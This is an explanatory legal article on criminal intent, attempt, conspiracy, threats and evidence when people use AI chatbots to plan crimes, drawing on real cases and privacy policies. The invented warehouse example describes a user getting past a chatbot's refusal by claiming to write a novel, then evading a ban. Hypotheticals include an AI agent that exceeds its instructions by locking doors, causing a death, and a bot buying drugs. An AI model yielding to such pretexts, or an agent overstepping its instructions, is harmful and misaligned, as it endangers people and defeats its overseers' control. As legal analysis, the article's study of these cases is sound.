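# Criminal Intent, Foreseeability and Liability When People Use AI Chatbots to Plan Crimes

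## Background: what a chatbot records and how the law grades fault

A chatbot is a program in which an AI model writes replies to a person's messages. Most people use chatbots for work, study or advice, but a few use them to prepare crimes. Courts then have to decide what crime, if any, the user committed and whether the company that ran the model shares responsibility. Both questions depend largely on what people intended, knew or ought to have foreseen. Courts usually have to infer this from conduct, but a chatbot conversation gives them more direct evidence, because the user typed his questions in his own words and the company usually kept a copy.

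American law gives that copy little special protection. According to *When Conversations with AI Become Evidence* (Malkin, 2026), chats with an AI platform lack the legal confidentiality that covers talks with a lawyer or therapist. Police and litigants can obtain them through a warrant, subpoena or discovery (the exchange of evidence before a civil trial).

### What a prompt log contains

A prompt log is the stored record of a user's messages and the model's answers, together with the account data, automated warnings and review notes that the company attaches to them. Under Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, the company collects what people type, say and upload to its Gemini chatbot, and what Gemini generates in return, including summaries of chats and the "thinking steps" the model writes before answering. Those steps could matter in court because they might record a suspicion that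 a request is preparation for a crime, even if no employee ever read it.

OpenAI also collects information that ties a conversation to a person. The May 2026 version of its *US privacy policy* lists a user's name, contact details, date of birth and payment information. It also lists the IP address, the date and time of each request, the device's name and identifiers, and the device's general location. Prosecutors need this information almost as much as the conversation itself, because it helps show who was typing and when.

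Many chatbots also keep a "memory" of details from earlier chats, which they use to tailor later ones. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the company stores saved memories separately from the chat history, so deleting a conversation does not necessarily delete the memory ChatGPT drew from it. Users can view a summary of what ChatGPT remembers, but the summary may omit things. Even when memory is off, OpenAI may still use some context for safety in rare, high-risk situations.

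The provider may also add flags, which are automated markings of a conversation as a possible breach of its rules. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists the tools that produce flags, including classifiers (programs that sort text into categories), reasoning models, blocklists, and hash matching, which compares files with the digital fingerprints of known ones. According to *How long do you store my data?*, Anthropic, the maker of the Claude chatbot, keeps safety scores for longer than the flagged messages themselves. A court could therefore have proof that software rated a conversation as dangerous but be unable to check the rating against the conversation.

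One of OpenAI's trained reviewers may then read the flagged exchange, along with the surrounding conversation and the user's behavior over time. The reviewer decides whether to dismiss the matter, pass it on for closer review or act against the account. That decision, and any notes made in reaching it, are added to the log. They may be the most important entries in the log for a case against the company, because they show what a member of its staff had read and thought, not just what its software detected.

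### Who can see which part

Access to a log depends on how the user reached the model. The developer trains the model, and the provider runs it as a service and can see how people use it. Often one company does both, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. Another business may build a provider's model into its own product, such as a bank's customer-service chat. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide to criminal liability for lawyers, calls these companies creators, operators and integrators, respectively. According to the guide, operators and integrators can monitor chats because they control the interface between model and user. Cloud companies do not fit this scheme neatly, since the guide's "operator" is also the model's creator, while Amazon offers Claude to its own customers without having trained it.

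The bank's software would reach the model through a programming interface (API), a connection that sends prompts to the provider's computers and returns the answers. A person can also download some models and run them at home.

| Part of the log | Consumer app | Product built on an API | Model on the user's own computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages and answers | User; provider's software; reviewers in some cases | The business; by default the provider too | User only |
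| Account and device data | Provider; user in part | The business; the provider may see only a code for each user | Nobody collects them for the developer |
| Memory | Provider; user in part | Depends on the product | User only, if the software has the feature |
| Flags and scores | Provider; the user may see a warning | Provider; the business may receive alerts | None, unless the user installs a filter |
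| Reviewers' notes | Provider | Whichever company did the review | None |

More people can read chats in consumer apps than many users may suppose. Google sends a subset of Gemini chats to human reviewers, some of whom work for outside contractors, and disconnects the chats from the user's account before contractors receive them. Turning off the setting that saves activity stops review for product improvement, but Google still uses human reviewers to protect its users and the public. Employers can also have access, since the administrators of a ChatGPT business account can open what its members write. Parents who link their account to a teenager's cannot read the conversations, though OpenAI may alert them to signs of acute distress.

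When a business uses an API, the AI company can receive a customer's messages without knowing who the customer is. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends, but does not require, that businesses attach a "safety identifier" to each request, a code made by scrambling the customer's username or email address. The business then knows who the customer is, while OpenAI knows only that the same customer has returned.

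OpenAI tells software developers that its default logs for detecting API abuse may contain prompts, answers and classifier output. Approved customers can have the content left out. Under the strictest option, zero data retention, the provider does not store prompts or answers after delivering the answer. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (OpenAI, 2026) previews a system that looks for patterns across many requests while the customer keeps control of the content. OpenAI's staff would see only an alert's category and severity, while the customer would hold the full alert and the underlying text. Regardless of these arrangements, OpenAI retains images that a filter marks as possible child sexual abuse material for manual review.

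Under Anthropic's *Covered Models*, business customers using its most capable models must generally accept a period of data storage, although the company offers some of them a temporary exemption and is introducing an option to keep the data in a cloud the customer controls. Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, no employee can read the stored material by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open it in controlled circumstances, for example after a flag, and the system records every access in a log that the reviewers cannot alter. The log could settle a dispute over whether anyone at the company had opened a particular chat. When a business uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's cloud platform, however, the retained data stay in that cloud, so a litigant may need to request them from a company other than Anthropic.

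When a person downloads a model and runs it offline, the developer receives no messages and has no account to close. Any record is on the user's own disk, where police may find it if they seize the computer.

### An act and a mental state

A log of what someone wrote does not by itself prove a crime. As Just Security explains, criminal liability generally requires a wrongful act (*actus reus*) and a culpable mental state (*mens rea*) at the time of the act. Offenses that require no mental state are rare. Imagining a fire is therefore not arson, and neither is starting one by accidentally knocking over a lamp.

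The usual American reference for both elements is the *Model Penal Code*, a template for criminal statutes that the American Law Institute published in 1962. The code is not itself law, but many legislatures have adopted all or part of it, according to Open Casebook's *The Model Penal Code's Answer*. New Jersey's *General requirements of culpability* (2022), for example, enacts the code's four grades of fault. The code defines an act as a bodily movement, so typing a prompt qualifies, but whether any statute forbids it is a separate question.

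Under the code, a person can be guilty for failing to act only if the statute defining the offense says so or another law imposes a duty to act. Someone who reads about a planned crime and stays silent therefore usually commits no crime by silence alone. This rule matters to a provider whose staff have read a worrying chat.

### The four grades of fault

The code ranks mental states from the most to the least blameworthy: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence.

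A person acts purposely toward a result when it is his "conscious object" to bring it about. LawShelf, a provider of online law courses, gives the example of a woman who puts a bomb on a plane to kill two of the passengers, and who therefore kills those two purposely.

She kills the other 98 people on board knowingly. She does not want them to die, but she is practically certain that the bomb will kill them, which is the code's test for knowledge of a result. Knowledge of an existing fact, such as whether a package contains drugs, means being aware of that fact. Awareness of a high probability that the fact exists can be enough, and this is the basis of the doctrine of willful blindness.

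A person is reckless when they are aware of a risk and take it anyway. A driver who overtakes on a blind bend, aware that a car may be coming, is reckless about the collision. The risk must be substantial and unjustifiable, and ignoring it must be a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave.

A negligent person fails to see a risk that he should have seen. Suppose the driver backs out at speed past a school gate at closing time and it never occurs to him that children might be there. The code again requires a gross departure, this time from the care a reasonable person would take. Civil courts require less, and ordinary carelessness can make a defendant pay damages.

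Proof of a higher grade of fault always satisfies a requirement for a lower one. Where a statute names no mental state, the code requires at least recklessness, so negligence suffices only when the legislature has said so. The grade can differ from one element of an offense to the next, and a defendant may have wanted one result while only risking another. Federal statutes use different terms because Congress never adopted the code. According to Just Security, most of them require that the defendant acted "knowingly", meaning that he knew the facts that made his conduct criminal, even if he did not know it was unlawful.

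### How sure the court must be

In a criminal trial, the prosecution must prove every element of the crime beyond a reasonable doubt, including the defendant's mental state. The US Supreme Court held in *In re Winship* (1970) that the Constitution requires this. In most civil suits, the person suing must show only that the claim is more likely true than not, a standard called preponderance of the evidence. This difference can change the outcome. For example, a criminal jury acquitted O. J. Simpson of two murders in 1995, but a civil jury found him liable for the same killings in 1997.

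The same chat log can therefore be enough to prove intent in a civil suit but not in a criminal trial. If jurors think a user probably meant what he typed but can reasonably read it some other way, they must acquit him in a criminal trial, whereas in a civil suit they should find against him on that point. A plaintiff who sues a company for negligence has to meet only the lower standard of proof and show only the lower grade of fault.

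### The warehouse

In an invented example, a man questions a chatbot in a consumer app over three weeks. He asks when his former partner's warehouse is empty, what its insurance covers, and how investigators tell arson from an accident. At one point the model refuses, but it answers after he says that the question is for a novel. A filter flags the chats, and a reviewer at the provider reads them and closes the account. Nobody tells the police. The man opens a second account, and the warehouse burns with a guard inside. He never wrote in his messages that he meant to set a fire.

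Much of this follows the process OpenAI has published for ChatGPT, from automated detection through human review to the loss of the account. Not notifying the police is also ordinary. OpenAI notifies them when conversations indicate an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", and describes most of its enforcement, including bans for violence, as a matter between the company and the user. Closing the account is less common. OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* describes a warning or a blocked answer as the typical response and reserves bans for "egregious behavior". By that standard, the reviewer in the example took the chats seriously. It is harder to say how seriously, because finding that a user broke a provider's rules is not the same as finding that a crime is about to happen.

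A known weakness of banning users is that they can open new accounts. OpenAI says it takes steps to detect and stop these accounts. For products built on its API, OpenAI can block a particular user's identifier, but it leaves the business running the product to stop that person from returning under a new one.

If the man set the fire, his fault toward the building and his fault toward the guard may be of different grades. He may have wanted the warehouse to burn, and he may have known that someone was inside, suspected it and gone ahead, or never considered it. His question about when the warehouse stood empty is relevant to all of these, but it does not clearly favor either side, because it suggests both planning and a wish to find nobody there. That wish would not be a defense to the charge of burning the building. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a conditional purpose is still a purpose unless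 the condition removes the harm the law is meant to prevent, and burning an empty warehouse still damages someone's property.

If he had asked the same questions of a model running on his own laptop, there would have been no reviewer and no account to close, and the only copy of his questions would have been whatever his software saved.

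## When typing a prompt is itself a crime

Most questions a person might ask a chatbot while planning a crime are lawful. According to Just Security, AI's involvement leaves the legal analysis of a user "essentially unchanged". The user must still have committed a criminal act to be guilty, and planning a crime is usually not one. The man in the warehouse example therefore probably commits no crime under American law until he acts outside the chat, even if he already meant to burn the building when he sent his first message.

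A few offenses consist of words, requests or images, and a user can complete some of them by typing. A user can also instruct an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks such as sending messages or operating other software, and the prompt may then begin the crime itself.

### Preparation and attempt

To convict someone of an attempt, prosecutors must prove that the defendant intended the crime and went beyond preparing for it. Under the older tests, courts asked how close the defendant had come to completing the crime. In *People v. Rizzo* (1927), a man drove around New York with armed companions, looking for a payroll clerk they planned to rob. The state's highest court overturned his conviction for attempted robbery because the men never found the clerk.

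*Commonwealth v. Peaslee* (1901) applied a similar test to arson. Peaslee arranged combustible material in a building, offered to pay an employee to light it, and later set out for the building with him but turned back. Oliver Wendell Holmes, then a judge in Massachusetts, overturned the conviction because the indictment charged Peaslee only with arranging the material. He indicated that a charge that included Peaslee's later acts could have succeeded.

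The *Model Penal Code* allows the police to step in earlier, once a person has taken a "substantial step" in a course of conduct planned to end in the crime. The treatise section *§ 27.09 Model Penal Code* explains that a person who acts on a criminal purpose is dangerous enough to justify intervention, even if he is still far from finishing. To protect the innocent, the code also requires that the step strongly corroborate the criminal purpose. It lists conduct that can qualify, including scouting the place, following the victim, and having the materials for the crime at or near the scene.

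A prosecutor could argue that someone who asks a chatbot when a building is empty is scouting it remotely. But courts have resisted treating talk as the substantial step that attempt requires. In *United States v. Gladish* (2008), a federal appeals court overturned the attempt conviction of a man who had discussed sex in an internet chat room with an undercover agent posing as a 14-year-old girl, but had made no specific arrangement to meet her. The court reasoned that the requirement of a substantial step would mean nothing if speech alone could satisfy it.

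Suppose the man in the warehouse example asks one of his three questions each week. In the first week he asks when the warehouse is empty. An arsonist might ask this, but so might a burglar or someone collecting his own furniture, so the question does not strongly corroborate a plan to burn anything. In the second week he asks about the insurance, which at most suggests a motive. In the third week he asks how investigators recognize arson, and gets past a refusal by saying that he is writing a novel. The pattern is now much more incriminating, but learning how to avoid detection does not bring him any closer to setting the fire, and a court would probably still call his conduct preparation.

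The second account does not change this, because evading a ban shows persistence but is not a step toward arson. The man probably becomes guilty of attempted arson when he takes fuel to the warehouse intending to use it. In a state that follows an older test, he might not be guilty until he is about to light it.

Even then he may not be guilty of attempting to kill the guard. The Hawaii State Legislature's *PART I. CRIMINAL ATTEMPT* enacts a version of the substantial-step test and, for an attempt to cause a result, requires a course of conduct "intended or known" to cause it. A man who merely runs the risk that someone is inside does not meet that standard.

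Criminal liability begins much earlier in China. Article 22 of its Criminal Law makes it an offense to prepare tools or create conditions for a crime, although courts may reduce or waive the punishment. By the third week, a Chinese prosecutor could argue that the man's research had created the conditions for arson, if there was proof of its purpose. European law is closer to the American position on this point. *Generative AI and criminal law* (Panattoni, 2025), a survey of the field, says that using AI to gather information for a crime is not a separate offense, though it could justify a heavier sentence for the crime that follows.

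### Asking a machine and agreeing with one

Solicitation is the crime of asking someone else to commit a crime. It is complete as soon as the person asks, even if the other person refuses, so Peaslee's offer to his employee could be a crime today even if nobody set a fire or went to the building. The same offer to a chatbot would not be solicitation, because the *Model Penal Code* requires a request to "another person". The code's definition of a person covers human beings and, where relevant, companies and other associations, but not software. OpenAI is a person in this sense, but a user who asks ChatGPT how investigators recognize arson is not asking OpenAI or ChatGPT to set a fire.

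Conspiracy requires an agreement. Under American law, according to Just Security, the defendant must knowingly join an agreement to commit an unlawful act and intend that the crime take place. In federal courts, at least two people must genuinely agree. *Sears v. United States* (1965) established that a person cannot conspire with a government informer alone, since the informer only pretends to agree. Canada's Supreme Court also held that pretended agreement is not enough in *R. v. O'Brien* (1954). Even if a chatbot endorses a plan, it has no intention of its own that the law recognizes, so it cannot be the second party.

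The *Model Penal Code* and many states take a one-sided, or "unilateral", approach, which offers a better argument for convicting the user. In *State v. St. Christopher* (1975), a Minnesota man agreed with his cousin to kill the man's mother, but the cousin was working with the police and never meant to do it. The state's supreme court upheld the conspiracy conviction because the defendant himself had agreed. The code also allows a conviction when the other party is not legally responsible, for example because of insanity. A prosecutor might argue that the other party need not be human either, since the defendant has shown the same willingness to commit the crime.

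The main obstacle is that the statutes still require an agreement with another person, even though the unilateral approach removed the need for a second guilty mind. Courts are not supposed to stretch a criminal statute to cover something merely similar. The defendant's beliefs also differ, because the man in Minnesota thought he had an accomplice who would help him kill, whereas someone who knows he is typing to a program has no such belief.

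A user might instead mistake software posing as a hired killer for a human being. The code's law of attempt judges a defendant by the circumstances as he believed them to be, so prosecutors could plausibly charge the user with attempted solicitation even though no human received his request.

Legislatures could change this by treating AI systems as persons, but some are considering bans on AI personhood. In *Several states considering ban on legal personhood for AI*, Kaste (2026) reports on a mass shooting that the gunman allegedly planned with ChatGPT. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, said that his prosecutors would charge "a person on the other end of that screen" with murder. American law gives them no way to charge the software. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) propose that courts treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for particular legal purposes without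 granting it personhood. They want to attribute the conduct to people and companies, so their proposal would not by itself make the machine a user's co-conspirator.

### Threats typed to a chatbot

A threat can be a crime in itself. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), a case about hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer, the US Supreme Court held that a state must prove the speaker was at least reckless about whether others would take his words as threatening violence. Someone who believes that only a program will process his words can argue that he saw no risk of anyone taking them that way.

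An older federal decision, *United States v. Alkhabaz* (1997), also helps such a user. Two men had exchanged emails about torturing women and girls, and one of them had separately published a violent story naming a classmate. An appeals court upheld the dismissal of the charges over the emails because the men had not written them to intimidate anyone. A user who vents to a chatbot and never contacts the target is in a similar position.

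Police in Florida arrested a woman in September 2026 over messages to Claude. She allegedly wrote that she was going to "shoot up the sheriff's" and, a day later, that she had a new gun (Dellinger, 2026, *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included ‘Threats’*). Anthropic's software flagged the messages, and its reviewers alerted the police. The charge, making written threats of violence, carries up to 15 years in prison. The woman told officers that she used Claude like a "diary".

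Florida's statute covers a threat sent in any manner in which another person may view it, and Anthropic's reviewers could view hers. That may satisfy the statute's wording, but *Counterman* still requires proof that she was aware of the risk. A privacy notice that mentions human review would help the prosecution only if she knew its contents. One of her alleged messages also included the words "last chance", which sound more like a warning to somebody than a diary entry.

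Darren Zhou's case, also in Florida, was easier to prosecute because he had allegedly contacted the victim as well. Colton (2026), in *Man Flagged by ChatGPT Pleads Guilty in Stalking Case*, reports that OpenAI alerted the FBI to messages in which Zhou described plans to kidnap and kill his former girlfriend. Detectives matched these chats to anonymous messages she had received. 爱范儿's *第一个被AI报警抓进去的人* (2026), a Chinese account, adds that Zhou told ChatGPT she did not know about the threats. That remark would have supported a defense against any charge based on the chats alone, since they could not have intimidated her if she had never seen them.

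No court had to decide the point, because Zhou pleaded guilty in August 2026 to written threats, aggravated stalking and unlawful use of a communication device. The judge withheld a formal finding of guilt and imposed eight years of probation.

Australian prosecutors can use a broader offense. In October 2026, Sydney police charged a man with using a carriage service, meaning a phone or internet service, to menace, harass or offend. He had allegedly told Claude that he would attack a local daycare center (Singh, 2026, *Man arrested after allegedly discussing Sydney childcare mass shooting plans with AI*). The offense depends on whether reasonable people would find the use of the service menacing, harassing or offensive. Australia's separate offense of threatening to kill requires a threat made to another person, with the intention that this person fear it. The broader charge is easier to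 bring because a chatbot cannot feel fear.

The man's lawyer called the words an outburst under stress and said there was "no weight behind" them. He also said his client had thought the chat was private, according to IT之家's *悉尼一男子告诉Claude“自己想枪击托儿所”，被警方逮捕* (2026), a Chinese news report. The warehouse example raises none of these problems, because the man in it never wrote that he would harm anyone or anything.

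### Offenses completed by the output

Some laws forbid making a particular kind of content, and a user can break them by prompting alone. The clearest example is the federal ban on producing obscene sexual images of children, which applies even if the child does not exist. In *United States v. Anderegg* (2025), prosecutors charged a Wisconsin man with using an image generator to make such images. A district judge dismissed the possession charge because the Supreme Court had held in *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) that people may keep obscene material in their own homes. He let the production and distribution charges stand, and the government appealed the dismissal. Images that show an identifiable real child fall under separate laws, which also forbid possession at home.

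If the provider's filter blocks the image, the user may still be guilty of an attempt. He has done everything he needed to do, unlike the man with the warehouse, who has only asked questions.

Panattoni writes that in the European Union, child sexual abuse material, including artificial material, is the only content that is a crime merely to create. Most other content offenses, such as those covering terrorist propaganda or non-consensual pornography, require the user to spread the material. She suggests that courts could sometimes extend existing terrorism offenses to making propaganda, depending on the wording of national law. She prefers this to a blanket ban on creating harmful content with AI.

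### Agents that act on instructions

Under the innocent-agent doctrine, a person who uses a blameless helper to commit a crime is guilty as if he had done it himself. In the English case *R v. Michael* (1840), a mother gave a nurse poison for her baby and said it was medicine. The nurse left it on a mantelpiece, where her five-year-old son found it and gave it to the baby, who died. The mother was guilty of murder, although she had not planned for the boy to give the baby the poison.

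The *Model Penal Code* holds a defendant liable for causing an "innocent or irresponsible person" to commit the act. Software is not a person, but a court can still treat an AI agent as the user's tool and the act as the user's own. Information Age's *Sydney man allegedly used ChatGPT in court data breach* (2026) reports a simple example, in which police charged a man over the breach and allege that ChatGPT helped write code and provided "coaching". If the allegations are true, the man committed the hack himself, however much of the code ChatGPT wrote.

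Instructing an AI agent can also be an attempted crime in itself. The code's list of possible substantial steps includes asking an innocent agent to carry out part of the crime. Suppose the warehouse's heating and sprinklers are controlled over the internet, and the man tells an AI agent to shut off the sprinklers and overheat the boiler until the building burns. He has probably attempted arson as soon as he sends the message, even if the agent refuses or cannot log in.

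Suppose the agent goes beyond the man's request and locks the doors to stop anyone from interfering, and the guard dies inside. The man remains responsible for the fire, because he wanted that result and the agent brought it about. His responsibility for the death depends on his own mental state and on how far the agent departed from the plan. Under the code, a reckless defendant is responsible for a result within the risk he was aware of, or for a similar harm that is not too remote or accidental. If he knew that the agent might take drastic measures in an occupied building, the fact that it locked the doors would do little to excuse him. In many states this analysis would be unnecessary, because under their felony-murder rules a death caused during arson can be murder even if the arsonist never meant to kill.

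Guilt is harder to assign when the user asked for something lawful. Pearson, in *Whodunit?*, mentions a shopping bot that Swiss police seized after it bought ecstasy online. If a user told an agent only to buy a surprise gift and it bought drugs, he would lack the purpose or knowledge that most drug offenses require. He might be reckless if the agent had done this before and he let it shop again, but recklessness is enough for only some offenses. Pearson proposes protecting users from liability for negligence while leaving them liable for intentional or reckless use. He argues that this would encourage people to use AI and push companies to filter out careless requests. But it would also give users less reason to check what their agents are doing, at least until they notice a risk.

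## What a prompt log proves about the user's intent

A prompt log is direct evidence that someone using a particular account typed certain words at a certain time. What that person wanted or knew must be inferred from the words, and lawyers disagree about how safe that inference is. In *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court* (Waldvogel and De Vynck, 2026), Michael Price of the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers says there is "no guessing" at what a chatbot user intended, because the log includes the background the user gave and the whole exchange. Steve Haney, the defense lawyer in the Palisades fire case, is less confident. He accused prosecutors of asking jurors to "read a man's mind through a search bar", as quoted in Levenson's *How ChatGPT conversations became ‘a treasure trove’ of evidence in criminal investigations*.

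The value of a prompt log as evidence depends on what the prosecution wants to prove. A log can be evidence of motive, planning, knowledge of a fact, or awareness of guilt after the event, but innocent people also leave logs that look like evidence of each.

### Motive and planning

A prompt log is usually weakest as evidence of motive. Most crimes do not require a motive, and most people who have a motive for a crime never commit it. Jonathan Rinderknecht, the defendant in the Palisades case, asked ChatGPT, "Why am I so angry all the time?" Prosecutors argued that he set a fire out of anger at society, but people also ask that question because they want to be less angry.

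In the warehouse example, the question about insurance suggests a financial motive only if the man would receive some of the money. If his former partner would collect all of it, the prosecution would need another explanation for the question, such as that the man wanted to know whether the fire would really hurt his partner financially. The man might also have asked because the two were still dividing up the business.

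Evidence of planning is stronger because it concerns a particular crime. It is strongest when the crime later matches a detail that an innocent person had little reason to ask about. Florida prosecutors allege such a match in the case against Hisham Abugharbieh, whom they charged with murdering two University of South Florida graduate students, one of them his roommate, in April 2026. According to the affidavit that Levenson describes, Abugharbieh asked ChatGPT, days before the two disappeared, what happens if someone puts a person in a garbage bag and throws it in a dumpster. When ChatGPT answered that this sounded dangerous, he allegedly asked, "How would they find out". Officials said they found the roommate's body in a garbage bag.

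If the affidavit is accurate, that match is hard to explain as curiosity. These are allegations, and Abugharbieh had not entered a plea when Levenson reported the case. Other entries in the affidavit are much weaker evidence. He allegedly asked whether he could keep a gun at home without a license, which is what a person trying to obey the law might ask. Ten days after the question about the garbage bag, he allegedly asked what "missing endangered adult" means, as anyone whose roommate had vanished might.

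A question asked out of fear can also look like planning. Ja-Zion Robertson, an 18-year-old in Virginia, asked Snapchat's chatbot, My AI, what would happen if he shot people who "step on my property with hostile intent". A prosecutor could argue that he was preparing an excuse for a killing, while the defense could argue that he expected an attack and wanted to know what the law allowed. According to Malkin, Robertson received a 25-year sentence for first-degree murder in September 2025. Levenson calls the conversation key evidence in the trial, which he dates to 2024. The conviction means the court did not accept the shooting as lawful self-defense, but it does not show how much the question contributed to that result.

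### Knowledge and awareness of guilt

A log can be good evidence of knowledge because it contains the model's answers as well as the user's questions. Suppose the chatbot had told the man in the warehouse example that a guard stayed in the building overnight. If the prosecution could show that he read the answer, he could hardly claim later that it had never occurred to him that someone might be inside. If he then set the fire, he would be at least reckless toward the guard.

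The same log could help him if the chatbot had wrongly answered that the building was empty at night, because his belief would matter more than whether it was true. The answer would not excuse the arson, but it would support his claim that he did not know anyone was inside. Either way, a court would have to consider whether he trusted the chatbot's answer, since many users know that chatbots make mistakes.

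Questions typed after a crime can show awareness of guilt. Ryan Schaefer, a student at Missouri State University, came under suspicion after someone damaged 17 cars in a campus parking lot in August 2025, and he let the police search his phone. According to the police report that Waldvogel and De Vynck cite, he had asked ChatGPT at about 3:47 that morning how much trouble he was in and what would happen if he had smashed several cars. He added, "Is there any way they could know it was me".

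Schaefer's messages included an admission as well as nervous questions. Malkin quotes one in which Schaefer wrote that he "was smashing the windshields" of strangers' cars. He pleaded guilty to felony property damage, so no jury had to decide whether he was confessing, joking or exaggerating. In July 2026 a judge sentenced him to five years of probation.

Without an admission, inferring guilt from worry takes several steps. In *United States v. Myers* (1977), a federal appeals court listed the steps for a suspect who runs from the police. Jurors must infer that he was fleeing, that he fled because he felt guilty, that he felt guilty about the crime charged, and that he committed it. The court overturned Myers's bank robbery conviction partly because he had also robbed another bank and might have fled for that reason.

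The motive behind a prompt was also unclear in the Palisades case. ABC 7's *ATF agent testifies linking arson suspect to dark web and AI use* (2026) reports testimony that Rinderknecht asked ChatGPT how to delete all his video messages from iCloud shortly after investigators served a search warrant. He might have wanted to destroy evidence of arson or to hide something embarrassing. People under investigation often have embarrassing things on their phones, whether or not they are guilty.

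The inference was easier in a Michigan civil case that Waldvogel and De Vynck describe. A tire salesman's former employer sued him for soliciting its customers. After the suit began, he asked ChatGPT whether Yahoo could still recover an email he had deleted, even under a subpoena. The employer said the question showed that he had tampered with evidence. The judge found "compelling evidence" that he had intentionally withheld information, and made him pay some of the employer's legal fees. His question was directly relevant to whether he had concealed evidence, which the judge had to decide. The deletion question in the Palisades case was less directly relevant, because the jury had to decide who started a fire.

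What a prompt log proves about intent depends on when the user typed the words. At the trials of Karen Read in Massachusetts, the lawyers disputed when a witness had searched Google for how long it takes to die in the cold. The defense's expert put the search at 2:27 a.m., hours before anyone reported finding the victim in the snow. Prosecution experts said that the witness had only opened the browser tab at that time and had searched after the victim was found. The earlier time would suggest that she knew about the death before others did, while the later one would suggest ordinary alarm.

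### The Palisades fire trials

Two juries in the Palisades case saw a large digital record and reached different results. A brush fire started above the Pacific Palisades neighborhood of Los Angeles just after midnight on January 1, 2025. It smoldered underground until January 7, when strong winds revived it as the Palisades fire, which killed 12 people. Rinderknecht, an Uber driver, had dropped off a passenger nearby shortly before midnight.

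The Justice Department's *Florida Man Arrested on Federal Criminal Complaint* announced a charge that the defendant started the fire "maliciously". Courts generally interpret that word in the federal arson statute to mean setting a fire deliberately or in willful disregard of the likelihood of damage. Prosecutors therefore needed evidence of both his state of mind and his having started the fire.

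Claims Journal's *10 Jurors Said Palisades Fire Suspect Isn’t Guilty* (2026) describes the evidence at the suspect's first trial, in June 2026. Location data from his phone put him at the clearing where investigators believed the fire began. He called 911 more than a dozen times. He paused while filming the firefighters to ask ChatGPT whether someone would be responsible for a fire accidentally started by a cigarette. He screen-recorded the 911 calls and the question. Prosecutors said he had started the fire with a barbecue lighter and was creating a false explanation to mislead investigators.

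The defense said fireworks were the likely cause. Haney told Levenson that the chat logs were "neither a confession nor a crime scene". He pointed out that investigators had found no searches about arson or how to start a fire, and no purchases of materials to start one.

The jury could not agree, and the judge declared a mistrial. Cramer, a reporter for the Los Angeles outlet LAist, says the jurors confirmed that they had split ten to two in favor of not guilty. One who voted not guilty told reporters that there was not enough proof. Prosecutors had presented Rinderknecht's use of ChatGPT as a sign of a disturbed mind, but she said he had been "just being human" and that she often talked to it herself.

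A second jury convicted him on November 20, 2026. The convictions were on both remaining counts: destroying property by fire and arson affecting property used in interstate commerce (Paoletto, 2026, *California man found guilty of starting deadly Palisades Fire*). He faces between five and 40 years in prison. His sentencing is scheduled for March 17, 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Man Who Asked ChatGPT About Cigarette Fire Liability Convicted in Palisades Fire* (2026).

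Other factors may explain this change, so it should not be credited to the log. *Rinderknecht retrial about to begin in Los Angeles* (Abel, 2026) reports that prosecutors had dropped one of the three original charges. They had also asked the judge to tell jurors not to consider whether firefighters put out the first blaze properly, an issue that had troubled at least one juror in June. *Jury Convicts Jonathan Rinderknecht in Palisades Fire Retrial* (Eastman, 2026) reports that the second jury cited Rinderknecht's own testimony as key evidence. Testimony gives jurors a chance to judge whether they believe the defendant, which a chat log cannot do.

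The meaning of the cigarette question may also have changed between the trials. Haney told reporters that prosecutors presented a cigarette as a possible cause at the retrial, although an investigator's affidavit had earlier ruled cigarettes out. The question could be a cover story if a lighter started the fire, but if a cigarette did, it looks more like a worried man asking about something he had just done. That reading would connect him more closely to the fire but make it harder to show that he meant to start one.

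### What a federal jury may see

Before a jury can weigh a chat log, the judge has to decide whether to admit it. Rule 901 of the *Federal Rules of Evidence* requires the prosecution to authenticate the log by offering enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that it is what the prosecution says it is. A provider can certify that its computers produced the record, but that does not establish who was typing, which matters if the defendant shared a laptop, an account or a home with other people.

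Courts have already considered what evidence links a defendant to a social media account. In *United States v. Browne* (2016), prosecutors relied on a certificate from Facebook to authenticate chats between a man and several minors. The appeals court held that the certificate could not prove he had written the messages, but it upheld his conviction because other evidence tied him to the account, including testimony from victims who had met him. In *United States v. Vayner* (2014), another appeals court ordered a new trial because prosecutors had shown jurors a profile page with the defendant's name and photograph but little evidence that he had created it.

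Account and device data, or personal details in the messages, might link a person to a chatbot conversation. But if a visitor uses someone's open account, a chatbot with a memory feature may mention the owner's job or family, which can make it look as though the owner wrote the messages. The user's own messages are therefore better evidence of who was typing than the chatbot's replies.

Once prosecutors have linked the defendant to the messages, the rule against hearsay does little to keep them out. Hearsay is, roughly, an out-of-court statement offered to prove that what it says is true. The rules exempt a party's own statement when the opposing party offers it, so prosecutors can use the defendant's messages against him. The exemption does not cover statements he offers himself, so he generally cannot use his earlier messages to prove his innocence.

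A chatbot's replies do not seem to be hearsay, because under the federal rules only a person can make a hearsay statement. An appeals court used the same reasoning in *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), holding that a Google Earth map pin was not hearsay because the program had placed it automatically from a set of coordinates. Prosecutors often do not need the reply to be true, since they offer it to show what the user had read. For example, ChatGPT answered "yes" to Rinderknecht's question about fault. Prosecutors could use that answer to show what he had read, but jurors would take the law on fault from the judge.

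Reliability becomes an issue if a party wants jurors to believe the model's assessment. Suppose the provider had kept a "thinking step" in which the model judged that the man was probably planning arson. Even if the hearsay rule did not exclude that judgment, it would not necessarily be reliable. In 2025 a committee of the federal judiciary published a draft rule that would hold some machine-generated evidence to the standard for expert testimony. A human reviewer's note is a person's statement, so prosecutors would need a hearsay exception, such as the one for routine business records.

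A judge can also exclude relevant evidence under Rule 403 if the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs the evidence's value as proof. Evidence is unfairly prejudicial when it encourages jurors to convict for a bad reason, such as dislike of the defendant. Chat logs carry this risk because users tell chatbots things that make the users look strange or unpleasant.

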